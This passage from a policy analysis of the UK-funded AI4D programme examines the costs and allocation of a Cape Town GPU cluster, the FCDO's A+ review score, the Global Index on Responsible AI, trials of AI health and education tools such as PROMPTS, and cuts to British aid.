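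The cluster would also meet only a small part of demand. At 80% use, 40 GPUs provide about 280,000 GPU-hours a year. A coalition led by the UN Development Programme has documented African demand for 7 million GPU-hours for training alone, so the cluster could supply 4% of that in a year. Divided among 300 users, the cluster's GPU-hours come to 78 each a month, or one GPU for a little over three days.

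### Buy GPUs or rent them?

Tsado and Lee make the best-known case for buying GPUs. They calculate that USD 1 million in cloud credits would support ten start-ups for two years, while the same money spent on GPUs in Africa would support 15 for at least five years, with twice the daily use, which works out to at least seven and a half times as much computing.

But their cloud price looks far too high. They assume that USD 5,000 a month buys one A100 for five hours a day, which is about USD 33 an hour. Large cloud companies charged about that much for a server with eight A100s, so they may have used the price of eight GPUs for one. Manouan and colleagues found that the newer H100 cost just over USD 2.20 an hour to rent in September 2025.

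At that lower price, the choice between renting and buying is much closer. If a B300 does the work of two and a half H100s, renting the same computing would cost about USD 5.50 per B300-hour. A cluster of 40 that was busy 80% of the time would save about USD 1.5 million a year in rent and pay back its USD 3 million purchase price in roughly two years, not counting electricity and maintenance. At 40% use, it would take four years. Owning is therefore better than renting only if the machine is busy and somebody keeps it running after the grant ends.

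Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, told the May workshop that a cluster loses more of its value in the first 18 months than in any later period, so a quick start and reliability matter more than top speed. If USD 3 million of hardware lost half its value in that time, each month it sat unused would waste about USD 83,000. Rising prices may mean that old GPUs currently hold their resale value better than usual, but researchers using them would still be at a disadvantage to competitors with faster ones.

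Owning a cluster has benefits that don't appear in these sums. Local engineers learn to install and repair it, and sensitive South African data can stay in the country. Cloud credits often expire within months, and according to Tsado and Lee, African users rarely get the newest cloud GPUs and may have to wait until American users have finished with them. But renting lets a project expand for a month and then stop paying. IDRC's plan to offer both is probably right, with steady work going to the cluster and the occasional huge job to the cloud.

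Other organisations have already made this choice, and several rent from Cassava. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged for some of its grantees in eight African countries to use Cassava's computing. A new charity in Rwanda, the AISCA Foundation, promises computing grants to 10,000 researchers and 25,000 innovators but gives no timeline, according to tech.africa's *AISCA Foundation launches in Kigali to back African AI with compute grants*. Cassava provided the charity's first funding and will supply the computing, so the grants could bring the company future customers. But if the charity delivers them, they would reach over 30 times as many researchers as the Cape Town cluster is meant to serve.

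A UN-backed accelerator offered GPU access and mentoring to 120 African ventures between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Opportunities for Africans. Only 20 places were for companies that already had a product and an immediate need for computing. The six-month programme is useful for a start-up testing an idea but short for a doctoral student.

South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) took a cheaper way to own hardware. Over ten years it moved 35 retired supercomputer systems to sites in 11 African countries and trained more than 700 people, according to CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline*. The old machines are poor for modern AI, but administrators learn to run a cluster on them, and a project like Cape Town's could hire or work with those administrators.

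Borrowing time on a foreign supercomputer is another option. Finland has offered to help South African researchers use LUMI (van Rooyen, 2026, *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*), but there was no deal by November (Whitehead, 2026, *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*). LUMI's successor will cost €387.8 million (UT HPC, 2026, *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI*), about 70 times the whole Cape Town budget. Even a 1% share of such a machine could be worth more to African researchers than 40 GPUs of their own, though they would depend on Finland's goodwill and could lose access at the next renewal.

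### Who gets to use it

Once the cluster is running, more people will want to use it than it can serve, so somebody will have to choose between them. At the workshop, Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, listed four meanings of fairness and warned that they can conflict: equal shares, equal waiting times, equal access for each institution, and extra help for under-represented groups.

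For example, forty GPUs at about 80% utilisation provide roughly 24,000 GPU-hours a month. Suppose a climate team in Cape Town asks for 18,000 hours, a speech lab in Ghana for 12,000 and a new team at a small university in Mali for 6,000. Their requests total 36,000 hours, 50% more than the cluster can provide.

| Rule | Cape Town climate team | Ghana speech lab | New team in Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
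| Hours requested | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Equal shares | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Equal waiting time | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Priority for under-represented teams | 6,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |

If the teams get equal shares, each can have 8,000 hours. The team in Mali needs only 6,000, so the other two split the remaining 2,000 from its share. If the teams wait equally long, all three finish after a month and a half, so each gets two-thirds of its request in the first month. If under-represented teams get priority, the scheduler serves Mali first, then Ghana, and gives Cape Town the remainder.

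Each rule has a drawback. If the climate team's model produces nothing useful until it has run for 10,000 hours, only equal waiting lets the team finish this month, but that rule rewards teams for asking for more than they need. Priority for under-represented teams fits AI4D's aims best, though it could leave experienced groups idle while beginners use up hours on failed runs. Equal access for institutions would matter most if Cape Town had ten teams and Mali had one. Cape Town would then get half of the machine, rather than the ten-elevenths it would get if every team had an equal share.

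The university's own demand could easily fill the cluster. The university says its existing cluster is increasingly oversubscribed and that the new one will relieve it. It also launched an undergraduate major in AI in 2025. Local users know the staff and can ask them for help in person, so they will tend to get more out of the cluster even if the allocation rules look neutral.

A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a fixed share of each month's GPU hours, perhaps half, for researchers outside Cape Town, including some for first-time users. The scheduler could lower a team's priority as it uses more hours, as many research clusters do. Reserved hours still unclaimed after a few days should go to whoever is waiting. The university should also publish each team's usage.

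Annette Hübschle's research on access, managed by the Mozilla Foundation, is meant to help with these choices. Her team will also develop tools for sharing the cluster fairly. Mozilla surveyed people about their computing needs at the Deep Learning Indaba in 2025 and again in August 2026. Conference surveys are quick, but they miss people who couldn't afford to attend or who gave up on a project because they had no GPUs. At the May workshop, participants described several abandoned ideas, including sign-language translation and transcribing court hearings in people's mother tongues. To find more ideas like these, Hübschle's team will need to interview researchers who never applied.

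### Power, staff and the years after the grant

The university plans to install solar panels on its upper campus that can produce about 180 kilowatts in full sun. It expects them to generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 26 kilowatts. A server with eight B300s can draw around 14 kilowatts, so five would need about 70 kilowatts before cooling. The panels would cover a little over a third of that on average and nothing at night. They should prevent about 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, but a busy cluster would cause at least twice that amount on South Africa's coal-heavy grid. The panels will lower the electricity bill, but the cluster will still depend on the grid and on backup power.

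Four new staff members will join the existing computing teams and share user support with the people who run ilifu. Without that help, each would have to support 75 of the 300 users, many of them beginners working in another country. Keeping the new staff may be harder than finding them. Korir and colleagues report that universities struggle to match industry pay for these skills, and Cassava, whose machine is in the same city, could compete for them.

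The university has named three ways to pay for the cluster after the grant ends: including it in the normal schedule for replacing computers, forming partnerships with African and international research networks, and charging companies that collaborate with it. Only the first would provide steady money, but that money would come from the budget of one university, which would have good reason to put its own staff and students first. Charging companies could help, but it would leave researchers with less time on the cluster.

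Korir and colleagues argue that hosts of shared computers pay an unfair share of the running costs, and suggest a mix of national subscriptions, donor money and paid use. Subscriptions look the most promising for Cape Town. If ten universities or governments each paid USD 50,000 a year, the USD 500,000 would probably cover electricity, repairs and a small team, and subscribers could insist on a guaranteed number of hours. It wouldn't cover new GPUs, which will be needed by the early 2030s, when the current ones will be out of date, and could cost another USD 3 million. The university would find subscribers more easily in 2028, with a busy machine to show them, than after the grant runs out.

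## How the programme measures success and what its first results show

The FCDO graded AI4D A+ in its first annual review, in April 2025, meaning the programme did somewhat better than officials had planned. The grade mostly reflects how much the grantees did, since it is based on counts of events, papers and people trained. There is much less evidence that AI4D improves lives. The best evidence comes from a text-message service for pregnant women in Kenya that already had hundreds of thousands of users before the current phase began.

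### The plan, from grants to better lives

Like most aid programmes, AI4D has a "theory of change", a plan that sets out how spending should lead to results. In the FCDO's version, grants pay for six outputs, which are things the programme can largely deliver itself:

1. Researchers get the skills and opportunities to put their evidence in front of policymakers.
2. They produce good research on how to govern AI and how it affects society.
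3. Developers get datasets that cover people whom existing data leave out.
4. University labs and networks train people to build and use responsible AI.
5. Grantees create AI tools for health, farming, education and other fields.
6. Tools that have proved their worth reach more people.

These outputs should lead to two outcomes, which also depend on governments, companies and the public. The first is countries adopting better AI policies, which the FCDO measures by counting the African and Asian countries that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The second is useful tools spreading, which it measures by the number of tools that have reached a suitable scale, the number of people they reach and the extra funding they attract.

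The plan depends on ten assumptions, which the FCDO lists in the review. Some are safe, such as continued interest in AI from funders and governments. AI4D needs to find out whether others are true. One is that policies based on local evidence will make a country's AI more responsible, which won't happen if a ministry publishes a strategy and then ignores it. Another is that AI can solve persistent social and economic problems, which may be true of only some tools. A third is that local leadership produces better results. That is plausible, since a team in Kampala knows Ugandan clinics better than one in London does, but AI4D has no comparison group to test it.

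The list also leaves out whether people can act on the advice, which is all that most AI tools provide. If a chatbot correctly tells a woman to go to hospital, she still needs transport, money and a midwife on duty. A programme could achieve all six outputs and change little because the services around its tools don't work.

### How officials arrived at A+

FCDO reviewers score each output A++ if it substantially exceeded expectations, A+ if it moderately exceeded them, A if it met them, and B or C if it fell short. Each output's weight sets how much it counts towards the overall score. The table gives the results for April 2024 to March 2025, with the milestones in brackets.

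| Output | Weight | Results (milestones) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaching policymakers | 23% | 66 cases of policymakers taking part in research (20); 13 publications for them (9); 22 engagements with senior ones (22); 27 events (10); 67 cases of people seeking out or citing African expertise (20); 11 policies informed (11) | A++ |
| 2. Research | 23% | 19 working papers and conference papers (10) | A+ |
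| 3. Data | 13% | 6 datasets (3); 513 downloads (400) | A+ |
| 4. Labs and skills | 23% | 28 labs and networks (25); 19 students supported (10); 85 people trained in inclusion (85) | A+ |
| 5. New tools | 18% | 57 health tools (47) | A+ |
| 6. Wider use of proven tools | 0% | No milestones | Not scored |

A simple calculation shows why the overall score is A+. If an A is worth 0 points, an A+ is worth 1 and an A++ is worth 2, the weighted average is

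(0.23 × 2) + (0.77 × 1) = 1.23,

which is closer to A+ than to A++. The result doesn't depend much on any single judgement. Suppose a stricter reviewer had given research and new tools an A, because each rests on only one count, and had also reduced the top score to A+. The average would be 0.59, which still rounds to A+.

### What the counts are worth

The grade therefore summarises the counts fairly, but the counts have weaknesses. Nearly all of them measure activity. IDRC has its own method for judging research quality but gave no scores in the first year, so the A+ for research reflects quantity alone. All 513 dataset downloads were of data from one lab in Ghana, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the data. The count of 66 policymakers may include fewer than 66 people, because the indicator counts instances of involvement and one official could appear several times.

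The milestones were also easy to beat. Grantees exceeded ten of the 13 and exactly met the other three. Officials recommended more realistic milestones for research after the programme produced almost twice as many papers as planned.

Three of the programme's first-year results exactly match their milestones: it trained 85 people, reached 1,100 people with its tools, and raised £950,000 in extra funding. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that officials entered the first year's results as the milestones to give themselves a starting point, since they say elsewhere that they set no milestones for outcomes that year. That is a sensible way to begin measuring, but meeting a milestone set this way doesn't show that the programme succeeded.

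The wording of the grades isn't consistent either. Officials described six datasets, double the milestone, as "moderately" exceeding it, but 57 health tools, 21% above the milestone, as "substantially" exceeding it. They showed some restraint with research and new tools, giving each an A+ even though its only measured result was "substantially" above the milestone, which could have justified an A++.

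More importantly, officials moved one indicator, the number of policies that AI4D informed, from the policy outcome to the first output because AI4D contributes to it directly. But this means that informing a policy now counts as part of the programme's work, when it previously counted as a result of that work. The policy outcome is now measured only by the Global Index.

The review's closest measure of benefits is the figure of 1,100 people, which is tiny for a programme of this size. It comes from tools that grantees developed in the first phase, mostly chatbots on sexual and reproductive health. One of them, BESHTE, gives young Kenyans information about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, a local slang, and about 500 students had used it. The review gives no evidence that more of them got tested or that fewer became infected.

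The score hardly reflects some useful work. In South Africa, for example, a team at Wits University and iThemba LABS built air-quality sensors for about USD 100 each and installed the first 30 around Gauteng province. The sensors send live readings to the national monitoring system. According to the review, the programme also had some setbacks. Few women with disabilities applied for a scholarship, so the organisers redesigned it, and officials took longer than expected to find partners for work on education, climate and disability.

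These results are modest, but the programme was only a year old. The first year was for setting up, and FCDO officials didn't expect any tool to reach a large scale. Journals take months to publish research, and a new lab needs time before it can train anyone. It would be unreasonable to expect measurable gains in health or income by April 2025.

The lack of outside scrutiny is harder to defend. The FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review, and a colleague from the same team checked its quality. They know the programme best, but they also have reasons to present it well. The review illustrates this risk by listing the release of the first Global Index among the milestones AI4D had met, although the data for that edition ended in November 2023, five months before the current phase began. IDRC and USAID funded that edition, not the FCDO.

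### The first-phase evaluation and the missing second review

In early 2024, IDRC commissioned Genesis Analytics, a consultancy, to assess what the programme's first phase had achieved and advise on the next one. According to the FCDO's summary, the evaluators described AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of its ethical use, but thought it could do more to connect researchers with companies, governments and other potential users of their tools. IDRC then gave its innovation networks a larger research role alongside their support for new tools, and set up the mentoring scheme at the African Centre for Technology Studies.

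The scheme has supported 13 innovators. Its staff found no published account of anyone using such mentoring methods in Africa, so they are adjusting theirs as they go. The FCDO also learned that researchers are most interested in training on inclusion when it has direct technical relevance to their work. This gives some support to another of the ten assumptions, that innovators are open to responsible methods. These findings do not show whether the first phase made people healthier or better off, and the evaluation seems to have dealt mainly with the programme's role and reach.

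The FCDO should have reviewed the second year in about April 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the result. In an article about the ministry's 2026 budget, ICTworks, a website on technology in development, still cited the A+ as the latest published score. The second review would be much more informative than the first, because officials planned to include the first scores for research quality and most of the 34 projects would have been running for at least a year.

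Other checks on British aid are getting weaker. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the official watchdog, has had 40% less money for its reviews since April 2026, according to its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). A month before the cut, the FCDO (2026) published an evaluation strategy that commits it to decisions "grounded in robust evidence". Publishing the overdue AI4D review would be an easy first step towards meeting that commitment.

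### How the Global Index scores countries

The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks countries by how well they govern AI, with an emphasis on human rights. For the first edition, 138 researchers each answered 1,862 questions about one country, covering 19 topics such as children's rights, public procurement and redress for people harmed by AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) sorts the evidence into three pillars: government frameworks (laws, strategies and guidelines), government actions, and the work of universities, companies and charities.

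According to *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025), government frameworks and government actions each make up 40% of a country's Index score, and the third pillar makes up 20%. The Index then multiplies this score by a coefficient based on measures such as the rule of law, control of corruption and freedom of expression, which reduces the scores of countries with weaker institutions. The lowest possible coefficient is 0.25.

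Suppose a country scores 50 for frameworks, 30 for actions and 40 for other groups. Its weighted score is

(0.4 × 50) + (0.4 × 30) + (0.2 × 40) = 40.

With a coefficient of 0.5 for each pillar, the final score is 20. If the government then reduces corruption and the coefficient increases to 0.6, the score rises to 24, even though the country's AI policy has not changed.

LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) presents the adjustment as a way to reflect how effective each pillar is in practice, since a good law is less effective where courts are weak. But the adjustment also makes the Index a poor measure of what an AI programme has achieved. Kumar and colleagues point out the more basic limit that the first edition mainly recorded whether rules and activities existed and did not test whether they protected anyone.

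### Why a higher score may not be AI4D's doing

The second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025, a period mostly within the current phase of AI4D. The average score was about 35 out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Researchers now distinguish more carefully between having a policy and carrying it out. They found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework existed, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South.

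The FCDO expects to report a positive result on this measure in its 2026/27 review. It probably will, but the two editions aren't directly comparable. Kumar and colleagues calculated an average of 5.83 for Africa from the first edition, while Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) gives 21.79 for the second. The average rose nearly fourfold in two years, but African governance of AI didn't improve that much. Over the same period, the Netherlands' score fell from 86.16 to 69.58 and the United States' from 72.8 to 53.34. When low scores rise and high scores fall this much, the main cause is usually a change in scoring, and the Center did revise its framework between editions.

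The FCDO's indicator makes this problem worse because it counts every country that improves, however slightly, and omits those that decline. If officials compare the published scores, they could report dozens of improvements that come mostly from the new method. They should ask the Center to score both periods with the same questions, or at least rely on measures it has compared across editions. One such measure is the number of topics that national frameworks cover. In the Global South, the average rose from 2.5 to 4.7, though 78% of the frameworks there are non-binding.

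Real improvements can have many causes too. Nigeria climbed from 80th to 38th in the Index and is now ranked highest in Africa, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI*. AI4D grantees helped draft Nigeria's AI strategy, so some of the credit can go to the programme. But the Nigerian government credits its own work on the strategy, digital skills and infrastructure, and the country's data protection rules that safeguard children also received praise in the Index. AI4D's Nigerian lab hadn't opened by April 2025, five months before the evidence period ended.

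African countries were also adopting AI strategies whether or not AI4D helped. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists nine that did so in 2024 or 2025, including Algeria, Libya, Mauritania and Zambia. The FCDO lists grantees as having helped to draft the strategies of only two of the nine, Kenya and Nigeria. Egypt, which has no AI4D lab, ranks second in Africa.

A much better test than a simple count would compare the change in countries where AI4D has worked closely with governments with the change in similar countries where it hasn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because AI4D tends to work where officials are already interested.

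The organisations that fund and produce the Index have a stake in its results. The FCDO and IDRC pay for it, and the Global Center also runs AI4D's African Observatory, which tries to improve the policies that the Index scores. The East-West Management Institute helps run the second edition, according to AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, and is one of the four leaders of the Asia Observatory. There is no sign that anyone has altered a score, and the Center has promised to release its evidence so that others can check. But an outside body should verify the results for countries where AI4D works before the FCDO uses them to judge the programme.

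The Index may be more useful for identifying what to fix. In Africa, researchers found evidence of implementation for about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills, but 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Worldwide, only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithms they use. AI4D's policy hubs could use these findings to decide where to focus, whether or not later improvements can be attributed to the programme.

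### PROMPTS, the tool with the best evidence

AI4D's review names one tool that had reached a large scale, a Kenyan service called PROMPTS. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that works with public hospitals, developed it for pregnant women and new mothers. *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes how it works. Women get text messages with appointment reminders and advice for their stage of pregnancy. They can also give anonymous feedback on their care and text questions to a helpdesk, which sorts them by urgency and replies. The service works on a basic phone without an internet connection.

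Researchers tested PROMPTS in a randomised controlled trial, the most reliable way to find out whether a service works. In such a trial, people or places are assigned at random to get the service or go without it. If there are enough of them, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so any later difference probably comes from the service. The PROMPTS trial randomly assigned half of 40 health facilities in eight counties to offer the service, and followed 6,139 women through pregnancy and after birth. Assigning whole facilities, rather than individual women, made it less likely that women in the comparison group would hear the advice from others in the same waiting room.

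Women at the facilities with PROMPTS did slightly better in five of the six areas the researchers measured: knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the care they received after birth. The gains were between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a woman from the middle of a group of 100, ranked by their results, up two to four places. The trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs such as heavy bleeding.

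These effects are small, but PROMPTS is cheap to extend and had enrolled more than 750,000 women across Kenya by the time of the study. A small gain for that many people can be worth more than a large gain for a few hundred. The lack of effect on danger signs is more worrying, because seeking help quickly saves lives most directly. The trial of about 6,000 women was also too small to show whether PROMPTS prevents deaths.

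The trial also doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because it tested the whole service, and reminders and standard advice could account for most of the benefit. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the full service with a version that sent the same messages but had no AI in the helpdesk. AI4D should know this before paying for similar tools, since simple reminders cost less and carry no risk of misinterpreting a question.

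The FCDO deserves little credit for these results. In a photo caption, it says Jacaranda created PROMPTS "as part of the AI4D programme", and IDRC did support the service in the first phase. But the researchers had reported their results by June 2024, two months into the current phase, so British money can have contributed little to them. The UK's contribution will be to the next stage. When officials wrote the review, AI4D was planning to help PROMPTS expand to new countries and to study the results.

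That study matters because a service that works in Kenya may not work elsewhere. Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda partners with eHealth Africa to expand lifesaving PROMPTS support* describes a planned pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Nigeria has 1,047 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, so the possible benefit is larger than in Kenya. But the service would need to work in Hausa, and its advice to go to a clinic will help less where clinics are far away or short of staff. The pilot was designed to measure uptake and engagement, which would show whether women like the service but not whether it improves their care.

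### Other trials in poor countries

Most AI tools in development have much weaker evidence than PROMPTS. Their developers usually report a model's accuracy on test data, such as the 92% for AI4D's mosquito classifier. That is a useful first step, but the classifier improves health only if health workers use its results to decide where to spray. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that researchers should evaluate systems in real use more rigorously.

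In a trial outside AI4D, World Bank researchers tested after-school English lessons in Nigeria's Edo State. Secondary school students used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that six weeks of lessons raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice the largest effect of PROMPTS. However, students in the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from additional hours of study rather than the AI.

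The other trial gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no effect on average business performance over five months. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. This matters for a programme that aims to reduce inequality, because a tool that has no effect on average can still widen the gap between its users.

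Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which is far behind today's models. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes and might give struggling owners better advice. It wouldn't necessarily help them choose which advice to follow or find the money to act on it.

### The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact

AI4D's main response to this lack of evidence is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which launched in Cape Town in September 2025. J-PAL, the anti-poverty research centre, runs it with IDinsight, a research organisation that advises governments and charities. J-PAL (2025) says the alliance will fund research on the benefits and harms of AI tools in Africa and Asia, look for places where AI could do more good, and help effective tools expand. Studying harms is important because a trial that measured only average benefits could have missed the losses among struggling businesses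 in Kenya.

The alliance is part of a wider collaboration with Google.org that also funds J-PAL's Project AI Evidence. In its first round, the project helped launch four randomised trials and four pilot studies in seven countries, according to J-PAL. They cover education, labour markets, farming and other fields. J-PAL's priority questions include whether AI teaching tools help children learn and how early flood warnings can help people in danger.

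The alliance's £2.75 million will pay for trials of only a small share of the tools it covers. J-PAL offers up to USD 200,000 for a full trial under Project AI Evidence. If the alliance paid the same amount and spent its whole budget on trials, it could afford about 18. It will have other costs, so ten is more realistic. AI4D had 57 tools in health alone in its first year, and the alliance also covers tools from outside the programme.

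Testing every tool with a full trial would waste money. The best candidates are tools that are about to reach many people or could do serious harm if they fail. A chatbot with 500 users can start with cheaper checks, such as whether its answers are correct and whether people come back to it. But the FCDO shouldn't describe a tool as having "proven impact" on the basis of user numbers.

Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Recruiting people, following them for a year and analysing the results can easily take two or three years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Researchers can partly reduce this problem by testing new models quickly on real user questions and saving long trials for things that change more slowly, such as whether nurses trust the tool and whether patients act on its advice.

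The timetable is still tight. A trial that begins in early 2027 might not report until 2029, after the current phase of AI4D has ended. The alliance needs at least some results by mid-2028 to influence what the UK and Canada fund next. It should also publish the trials that find no benefit, which could keep the funders from expanding tools that don't work.

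## Whether the funding will last and whether it is a good use of aid

The FCDO has published its aid plans up to March 2029, when AI4D's current phase ends, but they don't show how much AI4D will get. It has promised nothing beyond that date. British aid is also shrinking quickly, so spending on AI has to compete harder with clinics, schools and emergency relief.

In February 2025, a year before the New Delhi summit, the government decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of gross national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. Aid will fall from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027–28, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), a report by the official aid watchdog, ICAI. About a fifth of the 2027–28 total will support refugees inside the UK. Ministers say they will return to the legal target of 0.7% when the public finances allow, but ICAI found no sign that anyone is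 planning for it.

The FCDO now has a fixed aid budget for three years, which makes multi-year promises a little safer. It used to raise or cut its own spending late each year so that total British aid hit the target exactly, and this made budgets hard to predict.

### Which budget pays for AI4D

The FCDO published the three-year plans on 19 March 2026, a month after the summit, in *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026). Only one line in the tables, for the Global Tech directorate at the FCDO's headquarters, is plainly about technology. It gets £24 million in the first year, £22 million in the second and £24 million in the third. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, pointed out that the FCDO hasn't said whether AI4D's money comes from this line or from the much larger one for research. The FCDO's *Annual Report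 and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) has more exact figures for both lines.

| | 2025–26 (spent) | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Tech | £39.1 million | £23.7 million | £22.1 million | £23.7 million |
| Research and Analysis | £418.0 million | £306.6 million | £229.3 million | £229.3 million |
| AI4D as a share of Global Tech | | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| AI4D as a share of Research and Analysis | | 4% | 5% | 5% |

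The shares assume that AI4D spends £11.6 million a year, the average it needs to use the FCDO's £53 million by March 2029.

The funding more likely comes from Research and Analysis, the directorate that runs the Global Research and Technology Development (GRTD) portfolio. The FCDO's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* uses the languages hub as an example of the portfolio's work. It also lists policy research, talent, data and computing among the portfolio's AI priorities, which closely match AI4D's work. The FCDO expects GRTD to spend up to £1 billion by 2030. The Research and Analysis budget line would total £995 million over the four years to March 2030 if the final year's budget were the same as the previous year's, so the portfolio and the budget line are probably almost the same thing.

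If AI4D's money comes from the Research and Analysis budget line, officials could protect the programme in full without taking much from anything else. But that line will fall by 45% between 2025–26 and 2027–28, and they may prefer to spread the cuts across programmes. In its equality impact assessment, the FCDO (2026) expects research and development spending to fall by 44% overall. A cut of that size would reduce AI4D's £11.6 million a year to £6.5 million, almost exactly what the FCDO paid in the first year. Over three years the programme would lose about £15 million, slightly more than the combined budgets of the three New Delhi projects.

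If the money comes from Global Tech, AI4D would take up about half of its £70 million three-year budget, leaving about £35 million for the directorate's other work. Vota suggests that AI4D could absorb "most or all" of the £70 million, but he compares five years of AI4D spending with three years of Global Tech money. The programme's size offers it some protection, because ministers would notice a cut, but also makes it the obvious place to look if Global Tech had to find a large saving.

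When the FCDO's annual report came out in July, officials had largely settled the 2026–27 budgets but hadn't divided the later money among programmes. *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026), by Bond, the network of British aid charities, criticises the lack of any breakdown within directorates. IDRC has already signed contracts with many grantees, which are harder to cancel than grants not yet awarded. A cut would therefore probably fall first on AI4D's later plans, especially bringing proven tools to more people.

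### Cuts in the countries where AI4D works

Country and regional aid to Africa will fall from about £1.5 billion in 2024–25 to £818 million in 2026–27 and £677 million in 2028–29, according to *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts* (Dunton, 2026). *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality* (Bond, 2026) puts the total fall at £874 million, or 56%.

AI4D gets its money through the FCDO's headquarters, so these cuts don't reduce its budget directly, but they do affect the countries where its grantees work. The FCDO supports AI4D labs in nine African countries. Four of those countries (Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania) will each receive just £5 million a year in country aid by 2028–29. South Africa will receive none, because the UK is ending country aid to every G20 member except Turkey. Cape Town's cluster and safety hub will be among the few things British aid still pays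 for in South Africa.

Some grantees also rely on the FCDO's local offices. The head of the AI4D lab in Kumasi gets separate money from the office in Ghana for policy work, according to the FCDO's review of the programme. That office has £5 million for the whole country, so it may not be able to keep funding this work.

AI tools also depend on public services that the UK has been helping to pay for. For example, the languages hub is supporting a telemedicine app for Sierra Leone, where the FCDO is likely to stop funding health programmes.

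AI4D's choice of countries could count against it when the funders decide whether to renew it. The FCDO wants its research to focus on fragile and conflict-affected places in Africa and in South and West Asia. Of the nine countries with FCDO-supported labs, only Ethiopia and Nigeria are on the World Bank list that the ministry uses to identify such places. Much of the Observatory's work will be in Southeast Asia, outside the priority regions. The pattern has a practical reason, which is that an AI lab is easier to run in Ghana than in South Sudan. AI4D can also reply that people in fragile countries can use its open datasets, but that argument would be stronger with evidence that some of them do.

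### New ministers and the July policy

The government published its development policy, FCDO's *The UK’s modern development approach* (2026), on 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham became Prime Minister. GOV.UK now labels it as a paper of the Starmer government. Kirsty McNeill has since replaced Jenny Chapman as development minister but, unlike Chapman, doesn't attend Cabinet. She and Miliband inherited the policy and the promises made in New Delhi.

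The policy has three priorities for spending, which are humanitarian relief, health, and climate and nature, with economic development supporting all of them. It also describes four changes in how the UK works. The government set these out in its reply to the International Development Committee's *UK Aid and Development Assistance in a Fracturing World* (2026):

- from donor to investor;
- from delivering services to supporting other countries' own systems;
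- from grants to expertise;
- from international intervention to local leadership.

AI4D fits the last of these well, since African and Asian institutions lead most of its projects. It fits the move to expertise less well. Yvette Cooper, in *Foreign Secretary statement on International Development*, described that change as drawing on "the best of British know-how", including universities and technology specialists, but AI4D mostly gives grants to experts who already live in the countries concerned. A minister could reasonably count that as building expertise, or could decide that it is the kind of grant the UK is trying to give up.

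Vota, who co-founded ICTworks, is more worried about what the policy leaves out. Digital development isn't a priority anywhere in it, yet the UK's 2024 digital strategy is still officially in force. That strategy has four main targets for 2030:

- help at least 20 countries halve their gaps in digital access;
- help at least 20 countries improve their digital public services;
- create or expand at least eight African AI labs, and help at least ten countries regulate AI;
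- help at least 50 million women and girls take part safely in the digital world.

AI4D has met the target for labs, but Vota could find no published budget for the other three targets. He also found no launch or budget for four programmes that the strategy promised, including a new phase of a programme that had brought digital access to 10.2 million people. He accepts that this doesn't prove the FCDO has dropped them, because new programmes can take a long time to design. But he warns that governments in Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere may write plans that depend on British money that never arrives. The FCDO could easily settle the matter by publishing which targets still stand and which budget pays for each.

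### The Science Breakthroughs programme

In May 2026 the UK announced another AI programme, AI for Development Science Breakthroughs, at its Global Partnerships Conference. It aims to find out how far AI can speed up scientific research that matters to poorer countries. According to the programme's official record, FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*, the FCDO plans three to five joint projects on problems such as weather prediction, drug discovery and hardier crops. The record describes the money as "small, targeted catalytic funding" and calls this an inception programme, so the programme is probably a trial run for something larger. The FCDO hasn't announced a budget.

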